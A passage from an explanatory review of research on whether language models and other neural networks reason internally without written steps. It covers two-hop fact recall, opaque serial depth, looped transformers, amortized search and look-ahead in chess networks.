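The model also had some success when the facts were in the prompt, mixed in random order with the facts of ten other chains. A direct link learned in training can't explain this, since the model had never seen these facts. But the model didn't have to recall them, because its attention could reach both facts in the prompt.

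The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. They then asked who created her favourite language, which requires the model to recall that Martin Odersky created Scala. They made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, with 63 kinds of question across the sets.

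The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written steps, it got about 20% of the two-hop questions right, almost a third of the highest score its knowledge of the real facts allowed. It can't have memorized these answers, because no text had ever connected the fictional person with the answer. The model also gave the correct answers clearly more probability than randomly chosen ones. So a language model can combine two facts it learned separately, and does so at least some of the time.

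Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact makes such a difference. They suspect that a model represents Hay differently when it has to produce her name than when it has to look up something about her, but they note that differences between real and invented facts don't explain why mixing the two works.

The grokked networks suggest a possible reason, since they needed only the second fact to have been used as a second step in training. In the experiment with Nadia, the invented fact always came first, and the model may have learned to use the real fact about Scala as a second step during its original training. If so, a model should do much worse when the first fact is real and the second is invented. The success with Nadia doesn't show that one real fact is enough regardless of its position.

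Balesni and colleagues warn that tests on real facts can make a model seem to reason when it is remembering the answer, and that tests on invented facts can make it seem incapable because the researchers taught it the facts in an unnatural way. Someone who had seen only their first experiment might have concluded that language models can't combine facts without writing out the steps.

### Changing the bridge entity, and newer models

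Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a rise in consistency, because Sacramento is the specific answer that a second lookup should give. But Haiku also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so we can't tell from a correct answer alone how much each path contributed.

More recent models answer a fair share of such questions. Redwood Research tested them on facts they already know and required an immediate answer. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts can have mentioned Tesla and radon together, so a direct association is unlikely.

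| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |

Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, but newer models aren't always better at this task, as Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Accuracy on three hops is close to what we would expect if each additional link succeeded independently at the same rate, which would give 36% (0.6 × 0.6) for Gemini 3 Pro and about 10% for Opus 4. Gemini 3 Pro seems to lose about the same share of its accuracy on the second unwritten link as on the first, so there is no sign that it can't handle a second one.

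These scores measure only answers, so they don't show where the models store the age, or whether they look it up before the element. But a model that gets 60% of such questions right has probably learned more than a few associations that happen to give the right answer.

### What changes when training removes the steps

Most of the models in these experiments learned from ordinary text and were not trained to leave out steps they had previously written, so their failures are not direct evidence of what stepwise internalization produces. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on two-hop questions in several ways, once with the necessary facts in the training data and once with questions about facts the model already knew.

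| Training | Facts in the training data | Facts already known |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| Answers only | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| Stepwise internalization | 28.8% | 36.3% |
| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% |

Stepwise internalization kept about 40% of the benefit of writing the steps when the questions used known facts, but it did worse than training on answers alone when they used facts from the training data. The same method did much better on nine-digit multiplication, where it reached 99%.

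The layer explanation makes the difference less surprising. Multiplication uses the same small set of digit products in every problem, so training can easily store them in the layers where the network uses them. A two-hop question may need any of thousands of facts as its second step, and deleting "John Lennon" from the written steps doesn't store his wife's name in a later layer.

Coconut gained almost nothing, though it should have an advantage because its thoughts go back through the lower layers, where the first copy of the facts is. The small CODI network did carry a bridge state in its thoughts, but Coconut's training doesn't require its thoughts to hold one.

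In Thinking States, the method that Amos and colleagues propose, a small additional component writes short thoughts in ordinary words while the model reads the question. It bases them on hidden states from the model's late layers. A second component compresses each thought into vectors and adds them to the next few tokens in the early layers. For the question about "Imagine", this could return the name "John Lennon" to the early layers before the model has to answer.

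Thinking States matched written steps on both sets of questions. This fits Biran and colleagues' explanation, since the model did well once it had the bridge entity in its early layers. However, Thinking States also trains the model on the correct content of every thought, so either difference from Coconut could explain the result. It also isn't implicit reasoning in the strict sense, because the model still produces the middle step in words, even though those words never appear in the text it reads.

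## Whether failure on longer problems shows a shortcut

A two-hop question has only one middle step, so we can't use it to test what happens as the number of steps grows. Someone who learns long multiplication on three-digit numbers can also multiply ten-digit numbers, though slowly and with occasional mistakes, because the procedure is the same. A model that gets nearly every three-digit product right but almost no longer ones may therefore never have learned the procedure.

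### An early version of the argument

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued along these lines in *Faith and Fate*, at a time when GPT-4 could answer only 59% of three-digit multiplication problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with factors of up to four digits, where the two lengths multiplied to at most nine (such as three digits by three, or four by two). This covered most of the possible problems of those sizes. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems held back from training, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it for 60 passes through the data made no difference. They found the same pattern on logic puzzles and on a task of choosing numbers from a list.

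Dziri and colleagues' explanation is that the model pieces together computations it has seen before. For example, 49 × 7 and 89 × 7 both start with 9 × 7 = 63, writing 3 and carrying 6, so a model that has seen one problem could reuse that step in the other. They counted how often each step of a computation, along with all the steps leading up to it, had appeared in training. These counts were much higher for problems the models got right than for those they got wrong.

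This is weak evidence against a general procedure, because long multiplication also reuses the same digit products. A model would probably learn the most frequent ones best. The researchers had no access to the models' hidden states, so they couldn't check how the models produced their answers.

Their results with written steps are more persuasive. GPT-3 also failed completely on larger problems when they trained it to write out the whole calculation. A lack of layers can't explain this, because each written step needs only a small computation. On one problem size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came after written steps that contained at least one error, so the model can't have relied on those steps alone.

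Even so, a model may know how to do each step and fail to find the right digits in a longer number. Errors also accumulate. If each of n independent steps goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that all of them are right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a model got 1% of digit products wrong, it would get all 16 products right 85% of the time when multiplying two four-digit numbers, and all 81 right 44% of the time when multiplying two nine-digit numbers. Dziri and colleagues prove more general versions of this result, which applies to any method that sometimes makes mistakes. A gradual decline in accuracy as problems get longer is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

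### What has changed since 2023

Later results show that transformers can multiply much larger numbers if they train on them. GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model than GPT-3, multiplied nine-digit numbers correctly essentially every time after Deng and colleagues trained it to write its steps. If its errors were independent, it made fewer than one per 10,000 single-digit multiplications. GPT-4, which they only prompted with five worked examples, got 0% on the same task. Without writing steps, GPT-2 Small also did well on nine-digit numbers after stepwise internalization, and GPT-5.5 did well on four-digit numbers.

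None of this refutes the claim that models trained on short problems don't learn to solve longer ones, because GPT-2 Small trained on nine-digit problems and nobody outside OpenAI knows which problems GPT-5.5 trained on. Small networks provide better counterexamples. For example, the one that Lin and colleagues trained on ordered equations also solved most problems one or two steps longer than any in its training.

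### Running out of layers

A model that can't write its steps may also fail because a problem needs more dependent steps than the model has layers, even if it can carry out each step correctly. Similarly, a person with room for only 12 lines of working would fail at a 13-step calculation.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how much sequential computation a network can do between one readable piece of text and the next. They break the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers, and find the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the previous one. Adding eight numbers in a tree, for example, takes a chain of three. Finding the breakdown that makes this chain as short as possible is usually infeasible for a whole network, so they calculate upper bounds.

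For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. For the smallest model, it is

4,370 + 8 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the depth, though it allows far more work in parallel.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different definition and give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

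depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each hidden vector and S the number of tokens. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. For a nine-digit multiplication problem and its answer, which take up 38 tokens, the formula gives 12 × (40 + 6 + 17) = 756. It gives the same number for eleven digits.

The network can't carry out 756 steps of long multiplication, though. It uses most of its depth to add up long lists of numbers when it multiplies matrices, so one step that a person would recognize may take a whole layer or more. Stepwise internalization trains the network to do more of the task within the same depth. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, this training doesn't increase the depth.

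### A lower bound for multiplication

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* analyzes transformers in which each attention head reads from exactly one position instead of taking a weighted average over many. It proves that such a transformer, with a fixed number of layers and heads, needs a written chain of thought to compute the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers, and that the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to N.

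The proof starts by fixing some of the input digits so that the attention heads focus on them. Each hidden state then depends on at most c of the remaining digits, where c depends on the size of the network but not on N. Each written token therefore also depends on only a few free digits, and fixing those digits fixes the token. If the chain of thought is short compared with N, one can fix every written token this way, including the answer, and still have many free digits left, so the answer would be the same whatever those digits were.

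This is impossible for parity, because changing any bit changes the answer. The paper shows the same for the middle digit of a product. The bound is close to the best possible, since a method based on the Fourier transform needs a chain of length proportional to N log N. The schoolbook method needs a length proportional to N².

The theorem is consistent with GPT-2 Small's 99% on nine-digit numbers, because it describes what happens as N grows without limit while the number of layers stays the same. A chain that grows in proportion to N could, for example, need one token for every 20 digits, and so none at nine digits. The theorem rules out a transformer of fixed depth that multiplies numbers of every length without written steps, but it allows one that does so for any particular length.

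Real transformers also use soft attention, which can average over many positions. The theorem's linear bound applies to parity too, yet one layer of soft attention can compute parity by counting. According to the paper, soft attention can also express multiplication without written steps if the network's numbers have unlimited precision. The theorem also assumes a model that must produce the middle digit immediately, whereas GPT-2 Small first writes the lower digits of the answer, each in its own forward pass.

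The paper's experiments give a rough idea of how many steps practical networks can skip. The researchers trained transformers on the parity of strings of up to 500 bits, with only every k-th running parity written down. This worked up to a k of about 3, so the networks could skip about two thirds of the written steps, but not many more. The researchers expect methods that gradually delete written steps to run into similar limits.

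### Eleven digits

Deng and colleagues could not get GPT-2 Small to internalize all the steps of multiplying two eleven-digit numbers, which they attribute to the model's limited capacity. When it wrote out some of the steps, it still got over 70% of the problems right and answered four times as fast as when it wrote them all.

Having too few layers is one possible cause, but the model showed little sign of nearing its limit at nine digits, where it got 99%, up from 95% at seven. The best parallel methods also need very little extra depth for longer numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention multiplication circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits, and that logarithm is about 9% larger for eleven digits than for nine. GPT-2 Small may have learned a method that needs more layers than that, in which case the limit comes from both the method and the network.

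Training may also have caused the failure. For each K-digit task that Deng and colleagues list, the written steps have 3K² + K − 6 tokens, so eleven-digit problems should have 368, compared with 246 for nine digits. Deleting eight tokens per epoch would then take 46 epochs instead of 31, and each training run was limited to 24 hours. Training was already unreliable at nine digits, where one of two runs failed.

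Deleting the steps starting from the end worked much worse than starting from the beginning, even for seven digits. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on earlier ones, and the model would have to compute them in the few positions just before the answer. It can spread the computation of the first steps across the whole input.

The model trained on eleven-digit problems, so its failure on them is not a failure to generalize to longer problems. Studies of internalization usually train and test on a single length. Deng and colleagues' nine-digit dataset contains only nine-digit factors, and the two-layer network that others analysed was trained and tested only on four-digit ones. These models' high scores show that they can solve new problems of the length they trained on, but not how they would do on other lengths.

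Testing such a model on shorter numbers could be more informative than testing it on longer ones. A network with enough layers for nine digits also has enough for eight, so failure at eight digits would suggest that it had learned something tied to the problem's length. That might not be a shortcut, since the network might just look for each digit in a fixed position.

### How to tell the explanations apart

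Researchers can separate a lack of layers from a shortcut by changing something other than the length of the problem.

| Change | If the network lacks layers | If it uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of dependent steps, different structure | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls when the familiar pattern is gone |
| More layers | It solves longer problems | Little improvement |
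| More loops through the same layers | It solves longer problems | Little improvement |

Changing the structure of the problems revealed a shortcut in Lin and colleagues' networks, which failed on equations that subtract a variable even when these were no longer than the earlier problems. In He and colleagues' shuffling task, however, deeper networks solved longer lists, as one would expect if the number of layers limited the length a network could handle.

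Adding layers isn't a perfect test, because researchers have to train the deeper network separately and it may learn a different method. It may also fail to use the extra layers, as Lin and colleagues' network did when they trained it from scratch. Recurrent-depth models allow a cleaner test, since researchers can run the same layers more times without further training.

### Do more loops solve longer problems?

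Kohli and colleagues used this test on questions that chain together many invented facts, for example by asking for a person's teacher's neighbour's boss. The facts covered 200 entities and 10 relations. Each relation was a permutation, so it never linked two entities to the same one. This prevents the shortcut of ignoring early values, which was available to Liang and Pan's network.

The model again looped through a block of four layers. Training started with two-hop questions and added the next length whenever the model got 95% of new questions right. Models that looped more often during training could learn longer chains. They did badly on even longer questions with the same number of loops, but could answer many of them with additional loops.

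| Loops during training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain solved with extra loops | Longest chain solved after training on at most 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops | 19 hops |

The weights stay the same, so the model must already have learned a procedure that works on longer chains and lacked only the sequential steps to finish it. Someone who tested the model with only eight loops could have mistaken its failure on longer chains for evidence of a shortcut.

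The course of training also suggests that the models learned a general rule. One model needed over 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four hops, then quickly learned chains of up to 19. A model that had learned 20 hops needed as few as 50 more updates to get over 90% of 21-hop questions right. This would be surprising if the model had to learn a separate set of patterns for each length.

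But extra loops help only up to a point, and they didn't help models trained with four loops or fewer. In the other models, the correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer grew at first, then shrank as the loops continued, a pattern called overthinking. The lead was also smaller on longer chains, so a smaller drop was enough to produce a wrong answer. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline, but accuracy on longer chains still stopped improving after about 15 loops.

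As one remedy, Kohli and colleagues end the loop when the model's prediction barely changes between rounds and the model is confident in it. The first condition alone often stopped the model too early, when its prediction had settled for the moment but was still uncertain.

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for a different task, working out which points in a network are connected. After L loops, its model can connect points up to 3ᴸ links apart, so four loops are enough for 81 links. A model that followed one link per loop would need 81 loops, so this solution is parallel. The paper proves that the learned rule that lets the model reach further also determines when more loops become harmful.

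Other models remain stable for longer. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a looped model that worked up to a depth of 60 on cellular automata, grids in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. All its training runs reached this depth when the model trained on rollouts, which show successive states of the grid. Rollouts are a form of step-by-step supervision, so this result is weaker evidence that a model would discover such a rule from answers alone.

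### Looking for steps in the loops

Once Kohli and colleagues' two-loop model has learned to answer new two-hop questions, the logit lens shows the steps in the expected order, with the bridge entity appearing first and the answer in a later layer. Early in training, the model answers familiar questions without a reliably readable bridge entity, which suggests that it has memorized them.

The evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a recurrent-depth language model with 3.5 billion parameters. They report that extra loops dramatically improve its reasoning, though they describe the model as a proof of concept. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), Huginn was trained on 800 billion tokens and can use up to 50 loops, which takes about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter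 model.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Huginn's loops can replace written steps. They told the model to give only the final answer to grade-school word problems from GSM8K.

| Loops | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11% |
| 8 | 4.47% |
| 16 | 4.78% |
| 32 | 4.93% |
| 64 | 4.70% |
| 256 | 4.62% |

With written steps and 64 loops, Huginn got 24.87% right under strict marking and 38.13% under more lenient marking. The loops may therefore mainly help the model produce each written step, which would reconcile these results with Geiping and colleagues' claim.

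Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate values in small calculations such as 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn worked step by step, the 6 should become prominent before the 7. In 67 problems that it answered correctly, the intermediate value and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer usually ranked higher. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate value ranked higher in most problems, which might mean that the model was using it to revisit its answer. The study found little evidence of hidden steps but didn't rule them out.

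The test could easily have missed internal steps. Lu and colleagues looked only at the last position, but Huginn could have computed the 6 earlier, when it read the 3. They also compared the two numbers only with the word "the", so they couldn't tell whether the 6 became prominent because it was the intermediate value or just because it was a digit. Their results also depended heavily on how they decoded the hidden states. For one hidden state, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while Huginn's own final layers gave digits.

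Still, the accuracy figures show that a model can have many sequential steps available and gain very little from them. Kohli and colleagues trained their model on chains that required the loops, whereas Huginn learned from general data. A model seems to need training that teaches it to use the extra steps.

### How far current models get

Most language models still have a fairly low limit on how many sequential steps they can take without writing them down. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in open models in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower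 than GPT-4.

Models have become better at answering without written steps. The growth rates in Redwood Research's time-horizon study from June 2026 imply that the length of task they can do this way doubles roughly once a year. Task length here is the time a person would need, which isn't a count of dependent steps. But if depth has hardly changed while performance has improved this much, many earlier failures can't have been due to a lack of layers. The earlier models probably used their layers less effectively.

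Other architectures could raise the limit much more quickly. DiffusionGemma, a model from Google, writes a block of text by refining all of it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates the model's depth at up to 608,016, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If people can read the intermediate versions of the text, the estimate falls to 23,571, because each round then counts as a written step.

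## Whether search is paid for in training or still runs inside the answer

A network that can take many sequential steps could use them for a long calculation or for search, which means generating several candidates and comparing them. Multiplying 17 by 23 takes several steps but no search, because each step follows from the one before. The obvious way to factor 391 into two whole numbers above 1 is to search. This means trying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, rejecting each, and stopping at 17, because 17 × 23 = 391.

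A network can multiply in internal steps without searching, because multiplication has a fixed procedure. Parity, chains of equations and two-hop questions also have fixed procedures, so a network can compute every intermediate value without choosing between candidates.

When a task does require search, the written trial and error can disappear in two ways. In amortized search, the trial and error happens during training, and the network then maps the question directly to the answer, much as someone who has factored many numbers may immediately recognize 391 as 17 × 23. In relocated search, the network still tests candidates such as 7 and 13 after it receives the question, but in its hidden states instead of in text.

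### Where the word "amortized" comes from

Amortizing a cost means spreading it over many uses. The term came into machine learning through statistical inference, where the goal is to find the probability distribution that best explains a piece of data. Researchers can run a new optimization for each piece of data, or train a network once to map any data to a good distribution. Training takes a lot of computation, but each answer then takes only a forward pass.

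Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, applies this distinction to AI systems in general. For a problem x, a direct optimizer computes

answer(x) = the candidate a with the highest score(a, x),

and it does so again for every new problem. An amortized optimizer starts from a set of problems xᵢ with known solutions aᵢ. Training looks for the weights φ that minimize

Σ loss(f_φ(xᵢ), aᵢ),

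and the answer to a new problem is simply f_φ(x). The score no longer appears, so the system need not evaluate any candidates when it answers.

Millidge's example of direct optimization is a chess program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of the game before each move. It needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while an amortized player would have to train on millions of games. Many systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, for example, used networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to choose the move.

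Nearly all neural networks learn in the amortized way, by learning to map problems to solutions, but training could still produce a network that searches internally, because search may be the best way to compute that mapping. Millidge considers this possible but thinks powerful search is hard to implement in a forward pass of fixed length, without loops or branching. Search could also form across several passes if information carries over from each one to the next, as happens with continuous thoughts.

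### What would reveal a search

Three kinds of evidence would help to tell relocated search from amortized search.

| Evidence | If the search still runs | If training has amortized it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected candidates | Hidden states contain 7 and 13 as well as 17, and what follows from each affects the choice | Hidden states may go straight to 17 |
| Effort | Harder problems need more layers or loops | Difficulty depends mainly on how familiar the problem is |
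| A changed goal | The answer changes to suit the new goal without further training | The answer still suits the old goal, unless training covered the new one |

None of these is conclusive. A network that guesses also gives several answers some probability, so finding 7 and 13 in its hidden states doesn't show that it searched. A standard transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, so extra computation can only show up as the answer appearing in a later layer. A network might also search for a goal that training fixed in its weights, and it would then ignore a new goal while still searching.

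### A search that training made unnecessary

Wang and colleagues built a task with a very large number of possible proofs by extending their comparison task, in which a network compares two people's ages or other attributes. They left a tenth of the values out of training and instead included comparisons between people with missing values and people with known ones. The network then had to compare two people whose values were both missing.

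For example, suppose training never gives the ages of Anna and Ben but does include the facts that Anna is younger than Carl, Carl is 8, Dora is 12, and Ben is older than Dora. Carl is younger than Dora, so Anna must be younger than Ben. Carl and Dora are the bridge entities, and the researchers chose questions that require two such entities.

The training set had 18,000 known values, 437,000 comparisons between people with known values, and 108,000 comparisons that involved one missing value. Each of the 2,000 missing values appeared in about 54 comparisons. A question about Anna and Ben therefore has about 54 × 54, or 2,900, possible pairs of bridge entities, most of which don't yield a proof. Each bridge entity in a correct proof is connected to more than 900 facts on average, and the question doesn't indicate which entities to use.

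After grokking, a transformer answered 99.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers found the same two parallel lookups and comparison inside it as in the simpler task. When they queried the network for the missing values, most of its answers were correct. It had gradually inferred these values during grokking, although the training text did not state them.

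Training could produce these values because the network needs an age for Anna that fits all 54 comparisons involving her in order to predict them. A single statement that she is the same age as Carl is enough to determine her age. If the 20 possible ages are equally likely, the chance that at least one of the 54 comparisons gives her the same age as someone else is 1 − 0.95⁵⁴, or about 94%. The other comparisons narrow the range further.

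So when the network gets the question, it apparently looks up an age for Anna and an age for Ben and compares them, without looking for Carl and Dora. That would mean the search was amortized. This is an inference from the results. Wang and colleagues instead present the experiment as evidence that storing facts in a network's weights can help with complex reasoning.

One could test the inference by changing the age that the trained network stores for Carl, then asking a question about Anna whose only proof involves him. The answer could change if the network still searches for a proof, but should stay the same if it has already stored an age for her.

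The network probably never tried out pairs of bridge entities, even during training. Training fitted one stored value to many comparisons, which made the search unnecessary. "Amortized search" therefore describes when the computation happened, and doesn't imply that training went through the same candidates as a person would.

Wang and colleagues also gave the task to two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo got 33.3% when it answered directly and 31.3% when it wrote its steps. Gemini's best score was 37.3%, but it got 11.3% when it had all the facts and wrote its steps, and in 70.7% of those cases it concluded that the facts didn't determine an answer.

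These results date from 2024 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. The comparison was also uneven, because the small transformer had trained on these facts for a long time, while the commercial models read them once. But it does illustrate the difference in computation at answer time, since the commercial models had to find a proof among thousands of facts for each question and the small transformer didn't.

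### Chess without a search tree

In Wang and colleagues' task, the model could work out every missing value during training, but this is impossible in chess because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a transformer could replace the search of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine.

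Researchers took the positions from 10 million human chess games and had the chess engine Stockfish rate every legal move for 50 milliseconds. This gave 15.3 billion ratings, which would take 8,864 days to compute one after another. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the rating from the position and the move. To play, the transformer rates each legal move in a separate forward pass, and a simple program picks the move with the highest rating. The program compares only the options for the next move, so any deeper search would have to happen inside the network.

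The table compares the transformer with engines that search. The ratings come from a tournament between the systems, and a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| System | Searches when it plays | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
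| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the transformer can't have memorized most of the solutions. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, with some help from Stockfish. The transformer receives only the current position and carries no plan from one move to the next, so it could switch between several ways to win without completing any. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among its top five moves when both rated all five as winning.

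The transformer learned much of what Stockfish's search produces, but not all of it. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, shows a similar gap, since a fairly small tree search adds over 500 points to the strength of its policy network (the part that suggests moves). Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing the systems too closely, because their training and inputs differ. It's unclear whether a larger network would close the gap to Stockfish.

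The results also don't show whether the transformer searches internally. In tests on smaller networks with a fixed number of parameters, those with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5% and 81.3% of puzzles, respectively. Going beyond 16 layers didn't help. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer could spread an iterative search over its layers, so greater depth might allow a deeper search. But depth helps with many kinds of computation, and they didn't examine the hidden states.

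### Looking ahead within one forward pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the hidden states of Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a move at the square where the piece lands.

They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player has to look ahead to the third move (counting each side's turn as one move) to see why White gives up the knight.

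The researchers used activation patching, replacing the hidden state at one square at a time with the state from a slightly altered board. They chose alterations that greatly affected this network but barely affected the weaker one, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss them. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square had an average effect large enough to reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the most influential remaining square had less than a third of this effect on the log odds.

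One attention head often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

Leela's policy network learned to predict the moves that a tree search favoured. This training was meant to amortize the search, and it produced a network that looks ahead somewhat when it chooses a move. Jenner and colleagues note that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer is similar in design and strength, and may also have learned to look ahead or search.

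However, a network can follow one line of play without searching. This one might have found the knight's move by pattern recognition and then represented only what follows from it. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines.

### Comparing two lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a chess network compares lines of play. The test used 609 puzzles with two good lines, one starting with move A and the other with move B, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. If the network compares the lines, disturbing its representation of the moves after B should make A more likely. Replacing the hidden state at the square of the third move in B's line with one from an altered board often had this effect. Doing the same to A's line often made B more likely.

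This is better evidence of search than two candidate moves in the hidden states would be, because the choice of first move depends on what comes later in each line. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also seemed to work on the two lines independently.

The network can also look somewhat further ahead. A probe predicted the seventh move better than chance, though with low accuracy. Some of the same attention heads handle the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different distances. But how much a head matters depends on the pattern of squares and on whether the line ends in checkmate, so the mechanism is far from a general search procedure.

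Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, the network might recognize a mating pattern around each third-move square and add up the evidence for A and B. The study also covers only two candidates at a time, while a tree search can consider thousands. At most, the results show that the network searches a few promising lines, which it finds using learned patterns.

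Cruz proposes testing the network on versions of chess with slightly different rules, which would be close to testing it with a changed goal. A network that only recognizes familiar patterns should keep choosing moves that suit ordinary chess, while one that works out consequences might adapt if the new rules affect how it represents those consequences.

### When the network finds a move and doesn't play it

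Even if a network looks ahead, its answer may depend on something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela's policy network to see which move it would choose after each layer. In one puzzle, early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output.

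These could be candidates that a search rejected. But they run from simple rules of thumb to more complex ones, so the network may be replacing one guess with a better one instead of comparing lines of play. The last layers matter most for hard puzzles, which would make sense if difficult positions needed more computation, but this is also compatible with either explanation.

Sometimes the network ranks the correct move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The third move was still readable and affected the output, so the look-ahead seemed to work normally. In 68.3% of cases the network ended up playing a quiet move, although the solution usually involved a sacrifice.

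They suspected that the late layers favour safe moves too strongly. To test this, they changed the hidden states in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But on a general set of puzzles, the same change also let it solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The change may therefore work partly by making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles whether or not the network has already found the solution.

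Sandmann and colleagues also ran the tree search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search devoted 93.1% of its effort to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move. The positions most likely never came up, and the network seems to have applied a preference for safety that serves it well in ordinary games. The complete engine, which combines the network with a tree search, finds the right move if it has enough time.

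The same network thus seems to do both kinds of computation. It looks ahead from the position it is given, but its final choice also depends on preferences it learned from past searches, and those preferences can fail in unusual positions.

### Searching a graph with one vector

Chess networks are hard to interpret because they have to judge positions as well as search. Finding a path through a small graph is a simpler task. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Brinkmann and colleagues identified an interpretable algorithm in a small transformer trained to find paths in trees.

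Finding a path doesn't always require a search, though. In a tree, starting at the root may mean trying several branches, but every point except the root has exactly one parent, so following parents back from the goal leads to the root without any choices. To show that a network searches, researchers would need graphs that offer choices in both directions, or evidence that the network follows branches it later rejects.

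The breadth-first search that Coconut's inventors claim for continuous thoughts would follow several branches at once. A written token has to name one next step, but a vector can be the sum of the vectors for several steps. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose one can get from A to B or C, from B to D, and from C to E or F, and the question is whether A leads to F. The thoughts could then be

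thought 1 = B + C
thought 2 = D + E + F,

where each letter stands for the vector of that point. The network only has to check whether the second thought contains F. Two thoughts are enough, even though a written search might go to D and E before it gets to F.

This kind of search would look different from trial and error. The network never rejects B, and it would need more thoughts for a more distant goal but not for a graph with more branches, until the vector held too many points for the network to tell apart.

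Liang and Pan cite several theoretical papers from 2025 on how continuous thoughts can help with parallel exploration and graph search, but theory alone can't show that training produces such a search. Their own 2026 experiments used CODI and chains with only one correct next value, so the thoughts never had to hold several branches. Zhang and colleagues swapped Coconut's thoughts on exam questions, but few of these call for a graph search, so the swaps don't test whether training produces one either.

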